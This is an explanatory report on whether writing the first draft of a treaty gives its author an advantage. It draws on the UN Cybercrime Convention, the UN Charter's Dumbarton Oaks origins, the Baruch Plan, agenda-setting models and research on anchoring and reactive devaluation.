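# First drafts and single negotiating texts in treaty-making

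## How a treaty text is drafted and what the claim about first drafts means

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states that creates obligations under international law. The writing usually starts from a single document, called the first draft or zero draft, which is the first full text that negotiators receive as a basis for talks. Negotiators often say that whoever writes this text shapes the final agreement. If they are right, a government with strong views on a subject should start drafting early; otherwise, it could save the effort and look for allies instead.

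The saying is hard to test because people use it to mean several things. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how states make treaties.

### From mandate to ratification

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a convenient example because the UN published its successive drafts. The talks began, as treaty talks generally do, with a mandate, which is a decision by an international body to open negotiations on a stated subject. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, an advocacy group's guide to the process, the UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 2019, and the committee negotiated from 2022 to 2024. Its mandate covered "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", so the General Assembly had set the subject before the committee had any articles to consider.

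Once a first draft exists, delegations go through it article by article, in a pass that diplomats call a reading. Square brackets mark wording on which the parties do not yet agree, sometimes only because nobody has discussed it. The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) describes how this usually starts. In an early round, the presiding officer invites delegations to bracket the passages that give them difficulty. Once they have done so, any brackets around the text as a whole can be removed.

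The result can be close to unreadable. *Texts*, Allan and Chasek's guide to studying negotiation documents, reproduces Article 2 of the Paris Agreement on climate change as it stood before the final round of talks. States were to "enhance [cooperation][support]" and to hold global warming to one of six bracketed ceilings, including "below 1.5 °C" and "as far below 2 °C as possible". Readers of such a draft can see the options but usually can't tell which states want each one, because the practice of attributing them has largely ended.

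Between readings, the chair or the secretariat (the permanent staff who serve the talks) issues a revised text, or a consolidated text if it merges rival proposals. The delegations then begin the next reading. For the cybercrime committee's session of January and February 2024 alone, UNODC, the UN office that acted as its secretariat, lists a revised draft, a further revised draft and a separate chair's proposal on five articles. The chair explained in a published UN note that she had rewritten the text during the session, with the secretariat's support, based on the first week's discussions. According to UNODC's explanatory notes (2024), the next version was based on the second week's discussions and states' comments on the five articles.

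Wording can stay in a text through all this simply because nobody has replaced it, and this is perhaps the simplest way a first draft's words could last. ICC's *AHC 6th to 7th drafts compared* (2024), which compares two of the cybercrime drafts, reproduces a footnote to the article on definitions in which the chair said she had kept the earlier draft's text for the time being so that informal talks on it could continue. But wording kept this way can still be lost. Drafts have no legal standing, as Allan and Chasek point out. In the UN climate talks, if the parties cannot agree even on a procedural conclusion, the issue moves to the next meeting without the draft, and some parties use that rule to get rid of proposals they dislike.

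Adoption ends the drafting. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the basic code for treaty-making, adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. In the cybercrime case, the United Nations' report of the last session records that it opened on 29 July 2024 and that the chair guided the plenary through the updated draft. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran called votes to remove certain human rights safeguards and lost every one, and that the committee adopted the convention. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*.

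After a treaty is adopted, negotiators authenticate the text as the definitive version. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, lists several ways to do this, such as initialling the text or passing a resolution. States then sign the treaty and, where the treaty requires it, ratify it, which means formally accepting it as binding. A state that has signed but not yet ratified such a treaty does not have to carry it out, but must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. More than 70 countries signed the cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. When signing or ratifying, a state can still attach a reservation that excludes or modifies a provision for itself, where the treaty allows, but it can no longer change the text for everyone.

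Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter may use preparatory work, such as earlier drafts, to confirm a treaty's meaning, or to find one where the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. Pratter writes in *À la Recherche des Travaux Préparatoires*, a law librarian's guide to such records, that American courts use them more freely than the Convention provides. A first draft may therefore affect how a judge reads a treaty decades later, although this is different from shaping the treaty itself.

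### Who holds the pen

The author of the opening text can be any of the following:

- One state. Poland submitted the first draft of the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1978.
- A group of states. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China wrote the Dumbarton Oaks proposals of 1944, the basis of the UN Charter.
- The chair. In the talks on the Biosafety Protocol, which covers trade in living modified organisms, the chair turned countries' submissions on the key issues into a negotiating text, as Kulovesi and colleagues recount.
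- A secretariat. The committee that negotiated the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants used its first meeting to ask the secretariat for a basic text.
- An expert body. At the Hague Conference on Private International Law, special commissions of government experts write the preliminary drafts, by a method that Pratter sets out; the 1980 convention on international child abduction came from the Hague Conference.

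These categories overlap. The Biosafety chair worked from states' submissions, and the secretariat had drafted the less controversial provisions. The Hague experts work for governments. Drafting also changes hands during negotiations. Kulovesi and colleagues mention a Canadian delegation that got its own proposal into the Stockholm negotiating text after laying the groundwork at the committee's third session. Crediting a treaty to "the drafter" therefore requires specifying which person is meant and at which point in the process.

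It can also be unclear which text was the first. On the fifth day of what was meant to be the last Biosafety session, the chair introduced a new text, and some key provisions differed significantly from the draft that delegations had received beforehand. The earlier document was the first draft by the definition above, but a delegate who had spent the week on the chair's version might reasonably disagree.

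Negotiators act as if it matters who writes the first draft. Allan and Chasek report long debates over whose version should be the starting point, and Kulovesi and colleagues advise every delegation to consider how it would prefer the initial text to be produced, including whether a secretariat's draft would properly reflect its views. This is good evidence that diplomats believe authorship matters, but weaker evidence that they are right, since a delegation might fight over the starting text out of habit or prestige, or because conceding the point would look weak.

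### Four claims under one saying

The claim that "the first draft matters" can mean at least four things. Each requires a different comparison between the actual negotiation and a hypothetical one in which someone else wrote the first draft.

| The claim | The comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The draft's wording survives. | How much of this wording is in the final treaty, against how much of it would have been there anyway had another party drafted |
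| The draft's structure decides which questions negotiators ask. | The issues and options that delegations debated, against those they would have debated from another opening text |
| The draft's author gets better terms. | What the author obtains under the agreement, against what it would have obtained had another party drafted |
| The draft changes the chance of any agreement. | How likely agreement was from this draft, against how likely it would have been from another |

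An invented treaty shows how wording from a first draft can survive without benefiting the state that wrote it. States A and B fish the same strait, and A writes the first draft. Its Article 4 reads, "Each Party shall limit its annual catch in the Strait to the tonnage given in Annex I." A's draft annex allows A 60,000 tonnes a year and B 40,000. Two years later the parties adopt the treaty with Article 4 unchanged, but the annex now gives A 40,000 tonnes and B 60,000. If the final tonnages would have been the same had B drafted first, even with a quite different Article 4, then A gained nothing by writing the wording that survived.

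This report reserves the term first-draft advantage for the gain in terms. For state A it is:

A's first-draft advantage = (what A obtains when A drafts first) − (what A would have obtained had B drafted first)

In the example, the advantage is 40,000 − 40,000 = 0. The fall from 60,000 to 40,000 does not count, because A may have asked for 60,000 only to have something to give away. If a draft by B would instead have left A with 30,000 tonnes, the advantage would be 10,000 tonnes, a quarter of A's quota. The treaty and A's first draft are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading the documents.

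The structure of A's draft can also shape the negotiation. Article 4 controls fishing by tonnage, but the parties could instead have closed the strait for part of the year or limited the number of boats, and B's fleet might have done better under either rule. If the delegations spend two years arguing about the numbers in an annex and never discuss a closed season, A's draft has determined what the negotiation was about. This may not have helped A, which might have copied the tonnage rule from an older treaty without much thought and might itself have preferred the closed season.

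A draft that gives its drafter better terms can also make agreement less likely. Suppose A's draft is demanding and would get A 45,000 tonnes, but the talks have only a 60% chance of success. With a draft by B, A would get 40,000 tonnes, with a 90% chance of success. If the talks fail, overfishing leaves A with 20,000 tonnes, its status quo. On average, A can expect 0.6 × 45,000 + 0.4 × 20,000 = 35,000 tonnes if it drafts first, and 0.9 × 40,000 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 38,000 tonnes if B does. A would therefore do better to let B draft, even though A has a first-draft advantage of 5,000 tonnes whenever the talks succeed. Kulovesi and colleagues seem to have this kind of risk in mind when they advise consulting key delegations early, on the ground that talks go more easily when the initial draft has more support.

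"Another party" also needs to be defined. A may gain 10,000 tonnes by writing the draft instead of B, but nothing by writing it instead of a neutral chair. Both figures could be correct, so a study that reports one does not establish the other.

### Why the comparison is hard to make

States negotiate a given treaty once, so no one sees what a different first draft would have produced. Counting the wording that the first draft shares with the final text can overstate the draft's influence, because some of that wording would be there whoever drafted it. According to Kulovesi and colleagues, the final provisions of environmental treaties, on matters such as entry into force and the choice of depositary, tend to be very similar across treaties because secretariats and legal drafting groups rely heavily on precedent.

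Wording that is not boilerplate can mislead in another way, by suggesting that whoever proposed it secured it. Allan and Chasek give the example of a campaign group that claims a victory when its language appears in a treaty, though some countries may separately have supported similar wording. The same caution applies to a state that drafts. The human rights safeguards in the cybercrime convention survived Iran's votes because other states voted to keep them, and those states might well have insisted on similar safeguards whoever had written the text. Researchers also can't always trace how the wording changed. They can generally obtain the first public version and the last, but the drafts in between often stay on internal networks or disappear from websites, and the drafts don't show which last-minute trade produced a given clause.

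Power is probably the most awkward complication. Allan and Chasek observe that some states have more influence than others, and that their ideas may appear more often and even affect how a document gets written. If strong states tend both to write the drafts and to get good terms, drafters will do well on average even if drafting itself gives them no advantage.

There are three views on what the missing comparison would show. The first is that the drafter gains, because everyone else must use up effort and goodwill to change an existing text. The second is that power and interests decide the terms no matter who drafts, even where the drafter's wording survives. The third emphasizes procedure. Its supporters argue that a single negotiating text, one document that all parties work on instead of rival drafts, serves every side if it stays in neutral hands. They usually cite the American mediation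 between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978 and the chairs' texts at the Law of the Sea conference.

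## The view that the drafter gains

Corporate lawyers hold this view with particular confidence. *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* (Badawi and de Fontenay, 2019), a study of merger agreements, begins with advice from a partner at a top American law firm: "Always grab the pen." James Freund stated much the same advice as an axiom in his 1975 guide to negotiating acquisitions. Lawyers reason that the drafter chooses which earlier agreement to use as a model and how far to tilt it towards the client, and that an advantage gained at this stage lasts into the signed contract.

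When a private equity firm borrows to buy a company, the lender's lawyers have traditionally drafted the loan documents, since banks make many such loans and save effort by reusing their own forms. According to Badawi and de Fontenay, the largest private equity firms now use their bargaining power to take over the drafting, and banks such as JP Morgan and Citibank may have to work from a borrower's unfamiliar text on a multibillion-dollar loan. The firms could presumably have used that power to ask for a lower interest rate instead. This suggests that they value control of the draft, although they may partly want to use one familiar form for every deal, as the banks did.

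Political scientists reached a similar view by studying committees and referendums. Researchers who had taken part in a complicated committee decision reported in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that, within a range of circumstances, someone could apparently control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was. In the same year, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out what an actor gains by being the only one allowed to put a proposal to a vote.

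Applied to treaties, the argument is that the government that writes the draft does not have to win most disputes over the text, because other delegations never raise them. They bargain from its numbers, keep its wording unless they care enough to replace it, and spend their time on the subjects it chose. Four mechanisms could produce this result, and they do not all work under the same conditions.

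### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or proposal to draw later judgements and offers towards it. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, describe two main explanations for it.

One is insufficient adjustment, an idea that dates from work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. People start from the number they have heard and move away from it step by step until they reach a figure that seems plausible, presumably stopping there to save mental effort. In the invented treaty on fishing in a strait, suppose that state B's officials would consider any quota for state A between 30,000 and 50,000 tonnes defensible. A's draft sets the quota at 60,000. The officials work downwards to 50,000, the first figure they consider defensible, and make that their counteroffer. If the draft had given A 20,000,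 they would have worked upwards and stopped at 30,000. The counteroffers differ by 20,000 tonnes, even though the officials' opinion of what is defensible is the same in both cases.

The other explanation is selective accessibility, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed in the 1990s. On this account, a number brings to mind facts that fit it. Petrowsky and colleagues give the example of a townhouse listed at $750,000. A buyer who sees that price notices the spacious backyard, modern baths and oak floors, and the price begins to look reasonable. Similarly, an official who reads "60,000 tonnes" may think of the size of A's fleet and the towns that depend on it before the state of the fish stock.

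Petrowsky and colleagues compared these explanations and six other proposed mechanisms in two experiments with 2,121 participants in total. They found that selective accessibility accounted for the effect of the first offer on the counteroffer. If this also holds for diplomats, simply taking more care over a draft may not protect a delegation, because the extra thinking would start from the same one-sided set of facts. The delegation would probably do better to settle on its own figure, with reasons, before it reads the other side's text.

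Anchoring can also hurt the drafter. A seller who underestimates what the buyer would pay asks for too little, and the buyer bargains down from there. A drafting state makes the same mistake in an annex if it underestimates how much the others would concede. A first offer can also reveal what its maker wants most, which the other side may exploit, and a very ambitious offer can make the recipient angry enough to walk away. Some experienced negotiators therefore advise against ever going first. Petrowsky and colleagues found an average gain for the first mover in the research they pooled, but the gain was smaller when more issues were under negotiation, and treaties usually cover many.

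### Setting the agenda

Agenda setting works even when nobody makes an error of judgement. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers an "agenda setter", a local official such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law has already fixed. Voters who would prefer a moderate budget may therefore approve a large one, because the alternative is worse. In Romer and Rosenthal's words, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

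They suggested testing the idea in Oregon, where school boards needed a vote for any budget above a statutory amount. That amount started from a figure related to the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year, so districts had very different fallbacks for reasons that no current official controlled. Where the fallback was below what the median voter wanted, the model predicts that a lower fallback leads to a budget at least as high, and often higher. The model also implies, oddly, that most voters can be better off if the board may raise some tax without asking them, since this gives them a better fallback when they vote on the rest.

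A version with two states shows what this could mean for a treaty. Suppose that states D and R are negotiating how many inspections a year a treaty should allow. At present there are none, so the status quo is 0. R would ideally like 4 inspections and D would like 10. D writes the draft. All these numbers are illustrative, and the cases with amendments extend Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, since their voters could only say yes or no. The example assumes that:

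- each state cares only about how far the result is from its own ideal;
- each knows what the other wants, and they negotiate once, on this issue alone;
- R accepts a draft if it is indifferent between accepting and the alternative;
- R's cost of amending is measured in the same units, so that a cost of 1 is as bad for R as being one inspection away from its ideal;
- if R had written the draft, it would have put down 4, and D could only have accepted or refused.

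If R must take D's draft or leave it, R compares the draft with having no inspections, which is 4 away from its ideal. A treaty with 8 inspections is also 4 away. R will therefore accept any number of inspections up to 8, and D writes 8 into the draft.

If R can amend freely, D gains nothing by writing the draft. R replaces whatever D wrote with 4, and D accepts because 4 is closer to 10 than 0 is.

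Now suppose that R finds amending the draft as bad as ending up one inspection away from its ideal. R can still get 4 inspections by amending, but it will accept any draft within one inspection of that number. D writes 5 and R leaves it alone. Anyone who later read the negotiating record would find an uncontested article and might conclude that both states had wanted 5.

Finally, suppose R can propose amendments but D has to consent to them. D writes 8 and refuses any change. R again has to choose between 8 and 0, and accepts 8.

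| Rule | D's best draft | Result | D's first-draft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| R must take it or leave it | 8 | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| R can amend freely | Any number | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| R can amend at a cost of 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| R can amend only with D's consent | 8 | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

When R can amend without D's consent, D's advantage equals R's cost of amending, up to a limit. At a cost of 2, D would write 6, and at a cost of 3 it would write 7. Once the cost reaches 4, R would lose no more by refusing the treaty than by amending it, so D can never get more than 8. The status quo sets this limit. If the site already had 2 inspections a year, R would refuse anything above 6, and if it already had 4 or more, D could not raise the number. A drafter should therefore gain most from the states that most need a treaty.

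D's first-draft advantage depends heavily on what is assumed to happen when R drafts. Suppose that D could amend R's draft at a cost of 1, and that R would then have to take or leave the amended text. D would change the number to 8, which is 2 away from its ideal, so its total loss, including the cost of amending, would be 3. R could prevent this only by writing 7. D would then get 7 by letting R draft and 5 by drafting itself. Its first-draft advantage would be 5 − 7 = −2, so D would be better off with the right to amend than with the first draft.

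Treaty talks seldom match the top row of the table, because delegations can put square brackets around wording they dislike without asking the drafter. Most of a negotiation is closer to the case in which a party can amend the draft but loses something by doing so. The result of 8 also leaves R no better off than without a treaty, and a government in that position might refuse out of resentment, so a sensible drafter would leave R some gain.

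### The cost of changing a long text

The size of the advantage in the third row depends on how hard it is to change a draft. A delegation that wants a change has to understand the article, decide that it matters, write something better and get its own ministries to approve it. It then has to persuade the other delegations, some of which will want a favour in return. If several of them have already accepted the wording, it has to persuade each of them to reopen it, so changes probably become harder as the talks go on.

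Length makes this worse. Badawi and de Fontenay point out that a very long document takes time to negotiate, and that a party in a hurry may accept terms it considers less than ideal. They add that this is a form of bargaining power, since the side better able to wait gives way less often. In treaty talks, the side in a hurry might be a government that has promised voters an agreement by a certain date, or a two-person delegation that has to cover four meetings.

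Small tilts can then add up. Suppose D's draft has 40 minor articles, each 0.9 worse for R than the wording R would have chosen, and R would lose 1 by contesting any one of them. R lets all 40 pass and loses 36 in total. R would have contested a single article that was 36 worse. On this reasoning, a clever drafter asks for slightly too much in many dull articles. In the merger agreements that Badawi and de Fontenay studied, the drafter tended to do better on complicated clauses that only the lawyers negotiate, but not on the large fees that the companies watch closely.

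R can instead refuse to work from D's text and submit its own, which replaces 40 small burdens with a single large one. This would help explain why delegations argue for so long about whose version to start from. The option also limits how far D can tilt its draft, because tilting it in too many places gives R a reason to write a rival.

### What the draft leaves out

Delegates can object to an article when the meeting reaches it, but they have no set time to raise a subject that the drafter left out. To add one, a delegate has to convince the meeting that it belongs in the treaty, find a place for it, and write the text before anyone discusses the substance. In the fishing example, a delegate from B who preferred a closed season to tonnage limits would have to do this.

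Omissions from a first draft are easy to miss, so their effect differs from the difficulty of amending an article that is already there. Delegations go through the text in front of them, and their instructions from home probably follow the same order.

A drafter can also lose some control by omitting a subject. Once the meeting agrees that the subject is missing, whoever writes the new article becomes the first drafter on that subject. If a government leaves a gap in the hope that nobody will notice, a rival may end up writing the article.

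### The Dumbarton Oaks proposals and the UN Charter

The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 is hard to treat as one country's draft, although it is sometimes offered as a case in which the first draft prevailed. In a letter in the State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, David Hunter Miller and James Brown Scott submitted draft articles for the peace treaty, including a League agreement, and hoped that these would "at least serve as a basis of discussion". But the League's founders eventually used a text that Miller, the American legal adviser, wrote jointly with his British counterpart, Cecil Hurst, according to *The League of Nations*, a review of Miller's history in The Spectator.

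The UN Charter is a clearer case, because 46 governments had to respond to an opening text written by the United States and its three partners. The four wrote it at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from August to October 1944. The Americans had wanted to use their own text. *The Department of State to the Soviet Embassy*, a State Department note from that summer, offered to hold the talks on the basis of "any or all parts" of a draft that Washington had sent to London and Moscow. The note does not show that the others agreed. Edward Stettinius, the American Under Secretary of State, became permanent chairman, but according to Papers Past's *Allied Talks Begin*, a newspaper report from the time, the Soviet delegation presented its principles first.

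The negotiators cared about wording. In *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations*, Stettinius told his superior that on the thirteenth day the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, was insisting on the exact language of the Soviet plan even where the joint draft already contained its substance. The Soviet delegation also had reservations about the name "United Nations", which it associated with the wartime alliance. The proposals, as reproduced in Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks* (1944), nevertheless open by giving the new organization that name.

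The four governments then agreed to use the proposals as the basis for drafting the Charter, according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Truman*. When the conference opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, its agenda consisted of the proposals, later agreements, and governments' comments and amendments. According to the State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor*, substantive work did not begin until 7 May because the conference was waiting for the four sponsors to finish a joint list of changes to their own text. This list, the United Nations Conference on International Organization's *Amendments Proposed by the Governments* (1945), contained only changes that all four accepted, and each remained free to propose more separately. Other governments had to fit their ideas into the sponsors' outline. United Nations records of the conference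 list their suggestions for one committee as amendments to "Chapter VIII, Section A" of the proposals.

The voting rule favored the sponsors less. In the committees, every amendment and every original paragraph needed a two-thirds majority. If all 50 states voted, 17 could block either one, but replacing a paragraph took 34 votes. A dissatisfied group large enough to delete a paragraph but too small to rewrite it had to choose between the sponsors' wording and a gap in the Charter. This is close to R's position when amendment is difficult.

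Much of the text survived. The proposals had listed "effective collective measures for the prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the organization's purposes, and Article 1 of the Charter still contains those words. The Charter also kept the basic design of a General Assembly of all members and a smaller Security Council responsible for peace. The sponsors and France stayed united on all the points they considered essential.

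The conference also changed a good deal:

- It added three chapters, with a declaration on non-self-governing territories and a trusteeship system to supervise some of them.
- It somewhat widened the General Assembly's powers and strengthened the provisions on economic and social cooperation.
- It put the paragraphs on the peaceful settlement of disputes, whose arrangement had drawn heavy criticism, into a more logical order.
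- It required that the settlement of disputes conform to "the principles of justice and international law", a phrase missing from the corresponding purpose in the proposals.
- It provided for a conference to review the Charter. State Department minutes show that the American delegation was willing to let two thirds of the members call such a conference, after first wanting three quarters.

Several of these changes filled gaps that the sponsors had left partly on purpose. Summers (1945), in *Dumbarton Oaks*, a collection published just before the conference, called the plan "admittedly tentative" and noted that many details were still to come. The biggest gap was the voting rule for the Security Council. At Dumbarton Oaks the Americans and British had wanted to stop any party to a dispute from voting on it, while Gromyko insisted on a special procedure when a great power was involved. American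 officials were still working on a compromise formula in January 1945, as the State Department's *List of papers* records. The leaders of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the rule, probably the most important in the Charter, at Yalta in February, before the other delegations met, and their formula went into the final text.

The Charter is good evidence that a first draft's wording and structure can last through a long conference with many critics, but much weaker evidence that the sponsors got better terms by writing that draft. The Charter could not take effect until the five major powers, including all four sponsors, had ratified it. Even if Australia or Mexico had written the opening text, the conference could hardly have adopted a Security Council that the United States or the Soviet Union would refuse to join.

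## The view that power and interests decide, whoever drafts

Supporters of the second view think the great powers' hold over the UN Charter was typical of treaty-making. They argue that the terms a government gets depend on what it wants, what it can offer and how well it would do without an agreement. In their view, a draft from another government might have led to different wording but much the same deal.

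### Efficient bargaining

One version of the argument comes from the economics of contracts, where Badawi and de Fontenay describe it as a dominant view for several decades. On this view, the parties choose the non-price terms that create the most value for the two of them together, and use the price to divide that value. If the first draft contains a term that wastes value, both sides have a reason to change it.

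Suppose A's draft of the fishing treaty requires B to fit satellite trackers to its boats. The trackers are worth $3 million a year to A and would cost B $5 million. B can offer A $4 million to drop the article, which leaves each of them $1 million better off. If the trackers were worth $7 million to A, the article would stay. A would also get the article if B had written the draft without it, because A could pay B $6 million to accept it. Whoever writes the draft, the treaty will require trackers if they are worth more to A than they cost B, and won't if they are worth less.

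This argument predicts which terms end up in the treaty, but not who pays whom. If B's officials treat A's draft as the baseline, A collects $4 million for dropping an article that it could never have forced on B. A would then have gained from writing the first draft, even though the article isn't in the treaty. Those who think bargaining is efficient would answer that well-informed officials don't pay to remove draft wording that isn't binding.

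The argument also depends on the parties knowing what each term is worth, being able to negotiate at low cost and having something to pay with. Large mergers come close to meeting these conditions. The companies are rich and well advised, there are usually only two of them, and negotiating costs little compared with the value of the deal. Even for mergers, Badawi and de Fontenay conclude that the effect of drafting lies somewhere between none and a clear advantage for the drafter. Treaty talks meet the conditions less well. They involve more parties, governments seldom pay each other in cash, and a foreign ministry may have little idea what a tracker costs a fishing crew.

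### Market size and the option to walk away

The political scientists Lloyd Gruber and Daniel Drezner argue that power decides who gets the better terms. In Gruber's account, some states can go ahead without the rest. The others then can no longer return to the old status quo, and they may join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before it existed. Drezner looks at the rules for global markets. He argues that a government with a large home market loses little by keeping its own standards, and that foreign firms will usually adopt those standards to keep selling there.

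The inspection example can show how this affects the value of writing the first draft. D wants 10 inspections a year and R wants 4. When each state could only accept or refuse the other's draft, D's advantage from drafting first was 4 inspections.

Now suppose D could set up a scheme with other states and shut R out of their markets. For D the scheme would be as good as a treaty with 8 inspections, and for R it would be as bad as a treaty with 9. If D drafts, it writes 9, the most R will accept. If R drafts, it has to write at least 8, or D will choose the scheme instead.

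| D's alternative to a treaty | Result if D drafts | Result if R drafts | D's first-draft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 8 | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| A scheme without R | 9 | 8 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

When R drafts, the threat to leave gains D 4 inspections, so D can do well without writing the text. Walking away can work even after the text is finished. The United States stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, and in 1994 governments revised the seabed mining rules it had objected to.

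In *Determining the Authorship of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Lugg, Lund and colleagues (2019) looked for the influence of power on the text of 493 trade agreements. Because trade negotiators work in private, the researchers inferred each government's preferred subjects and vocabulary from its previous agreements, then estimated how much of each text came from each signatory. The larger a country's economy was compared with its partners', the more of the text it appeared to have written, in some cases over 95%. A country's success therefore depended partly on its choice of negotiating partners.

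This fits the power argument but does not rule out a first-draft advantage, because the estimates cover whose language is in the final text, not who wrote the first draft. If the larger economy usually drafted first, some of what looks like market power could be the effect of drafting. A government can also get its own wording and still dislike the deal, as the United States did when it left the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

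### Who gets the pen and what they write

Mergers show how writing the first draft can look more useful than it is when the parties who draft were already strong. According to Badawi and de Fontenay, the best predictor of who drafts is whether the target company is for sale by auction. In an auction the seller nearly always writes the first draft; otherwise the buyer usually does. A seller with several bidders is already in a strong position, so a lawyer who remembers sellers doing well with their own drafts may be crediting the drafts with an advantage that came from the auctions.

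Badawi and de Fontenay dealt with this by analysing auctions separately and comparing deals that were alike in size, form of payment and other recorded features. They could not match deals on unrecorded features, such as how badly one side needed to sell, and they list bargaining power among the possible causes of the advantage they found. Researchers who study treaties can seldom do even this, because a treaty like the UN Charter has no group of similar treaties to compare it with.

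Drafters also choose what to write based on what they expect others to accept. Suppose that R can amend D's draft freely, and D knows that R will change any other number of inspections to 4. D may as well write 4 and save a week of negotiation. The article then passes unchanged, although drafting it gave D no influence over the number. Drafters who predict well what others will accept will see more of their text survive than those who predict poorly, and someone who counts surviving words could mistake this foresight for influence.

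### How drafting first can hurt

Some negotiators go further and say the drafter can end up worse off, partly because a draft, like any first offer, reveals its author's priorities. If A's text has nine paragraphs on trackers and one on joint research, B learns it can demand large concessions in return for accepting trackers. Governments that did not help write the draft may also feel insulted and resist articles they would otherwise have accepted.

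Readers may also think less of a proposal because of who wrote it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes experiments on this that Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger ran in the 1980s. In one, interviewers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, crediting the same plan to President Reagan, a neutral third party or the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The share of people who responded favorably was 90% when the plan was credited to Reagan, 80% for the third party and 44% for Gorbachev.

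Another experiment used a dispute at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises. Under the first, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the second, it would sell all the shares in two years if South Africa had not made enough progress in dismantling apartheid. Students were less likely to rank a plan as the bigger concession when they believed the university was about to adopt it. Among those who expected the second plan, 85% ranked the first as the bigger concession, compared with 40% of those who expected the first and 69% of those who expected neither.

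*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, by Maoz, Ward and colleagues, reports three later studies that tested the effect in a violent conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. In the second, Jewish and Arab Israelis both rated a Palestinian plan lower when it was attributed to the other side. In the third, Jewish hawks saw a proposal attributed to Israel's own dovish government as relatively bad for their people and good for the adversary, but Jewish doves did not.

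Some of this is sensible, because Gorbachev was unlikely to propose cuts that he thought bad for the Soviet Union. An American who knew nothing else about the plan therefore learned something from his name. The respondents were also not negotiating, and a diplomat who has read a whole draft has less need to judge it by its author. But governments often have to win support for a treaty from voters and legislators who have not read it, and the drafter's name could seriously weaken that support.

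Strong states may lose the most by writing the draft themselves. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008), which draws on peacemaking work in Northern Ireland and with Israelis and Palestinians, reports that weaker parties tend to receive a stronger party's unilateral concessions coolly, even when these would improve on the status quo, because the process feels humiliating. This observation comes from practice, not experiments. If it holds for treaties, the governments most able to control the drafting have a particular reason to let someone else do it.

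### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it wrote the first plan for putting atomic energy under international control. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, traces the plan to a board of consultants whose members included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In March the board proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work in the field. It left out penalties to avoid suggesting that Washington mistrusted the Soviet Union.

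President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch wanted to write his own and feared that the board's report, which was already public, would constrain him. He eventually accepted most of it, which gives some support to the view that first drafts tend to survive. But he added that punishment of violators must be certain and that no member of the Security Council could veto it.

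Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet delegate, offered a rival proposal that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons first, discuss enforcement only afterwards, and keep the veto. Neither government changed its position in the next six months. On 30 December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's rule on the veto, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and no treaty followed.

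A milder draft would probably have failed too, although the veto rule looks like a drafting mistake. The rule asked Moscow to give up a protection it had fought for at Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta, and Gromyko attacked it repeatedly. But Stalin had already started a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", which would rule out the board's version too. The Americans were equally firm about keeping their bombs until adequate controls existed, because they were rapidly demobilizing their conventional forces and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

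The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on papers from Stalin's archive, quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko is not a neutral witness, because he had defended the Soviet position at the time. But his recollection agrees with what Sobolev said in private.

The same papers suggest that American authorship was not the obstacle. In early December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, recommended using an American draft as the basis for a General Assembly resolution on arms reduction. Stalin agreed, and an Assembly committee adopted the resolution unanimously on 14 December. The two governments were also deadlocked over Baruch's proposals that month. The main difference is probably that the resolution urged further work on disarmament, while Baruch's plan would have put Soviet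 atomic facilities under foreign control.

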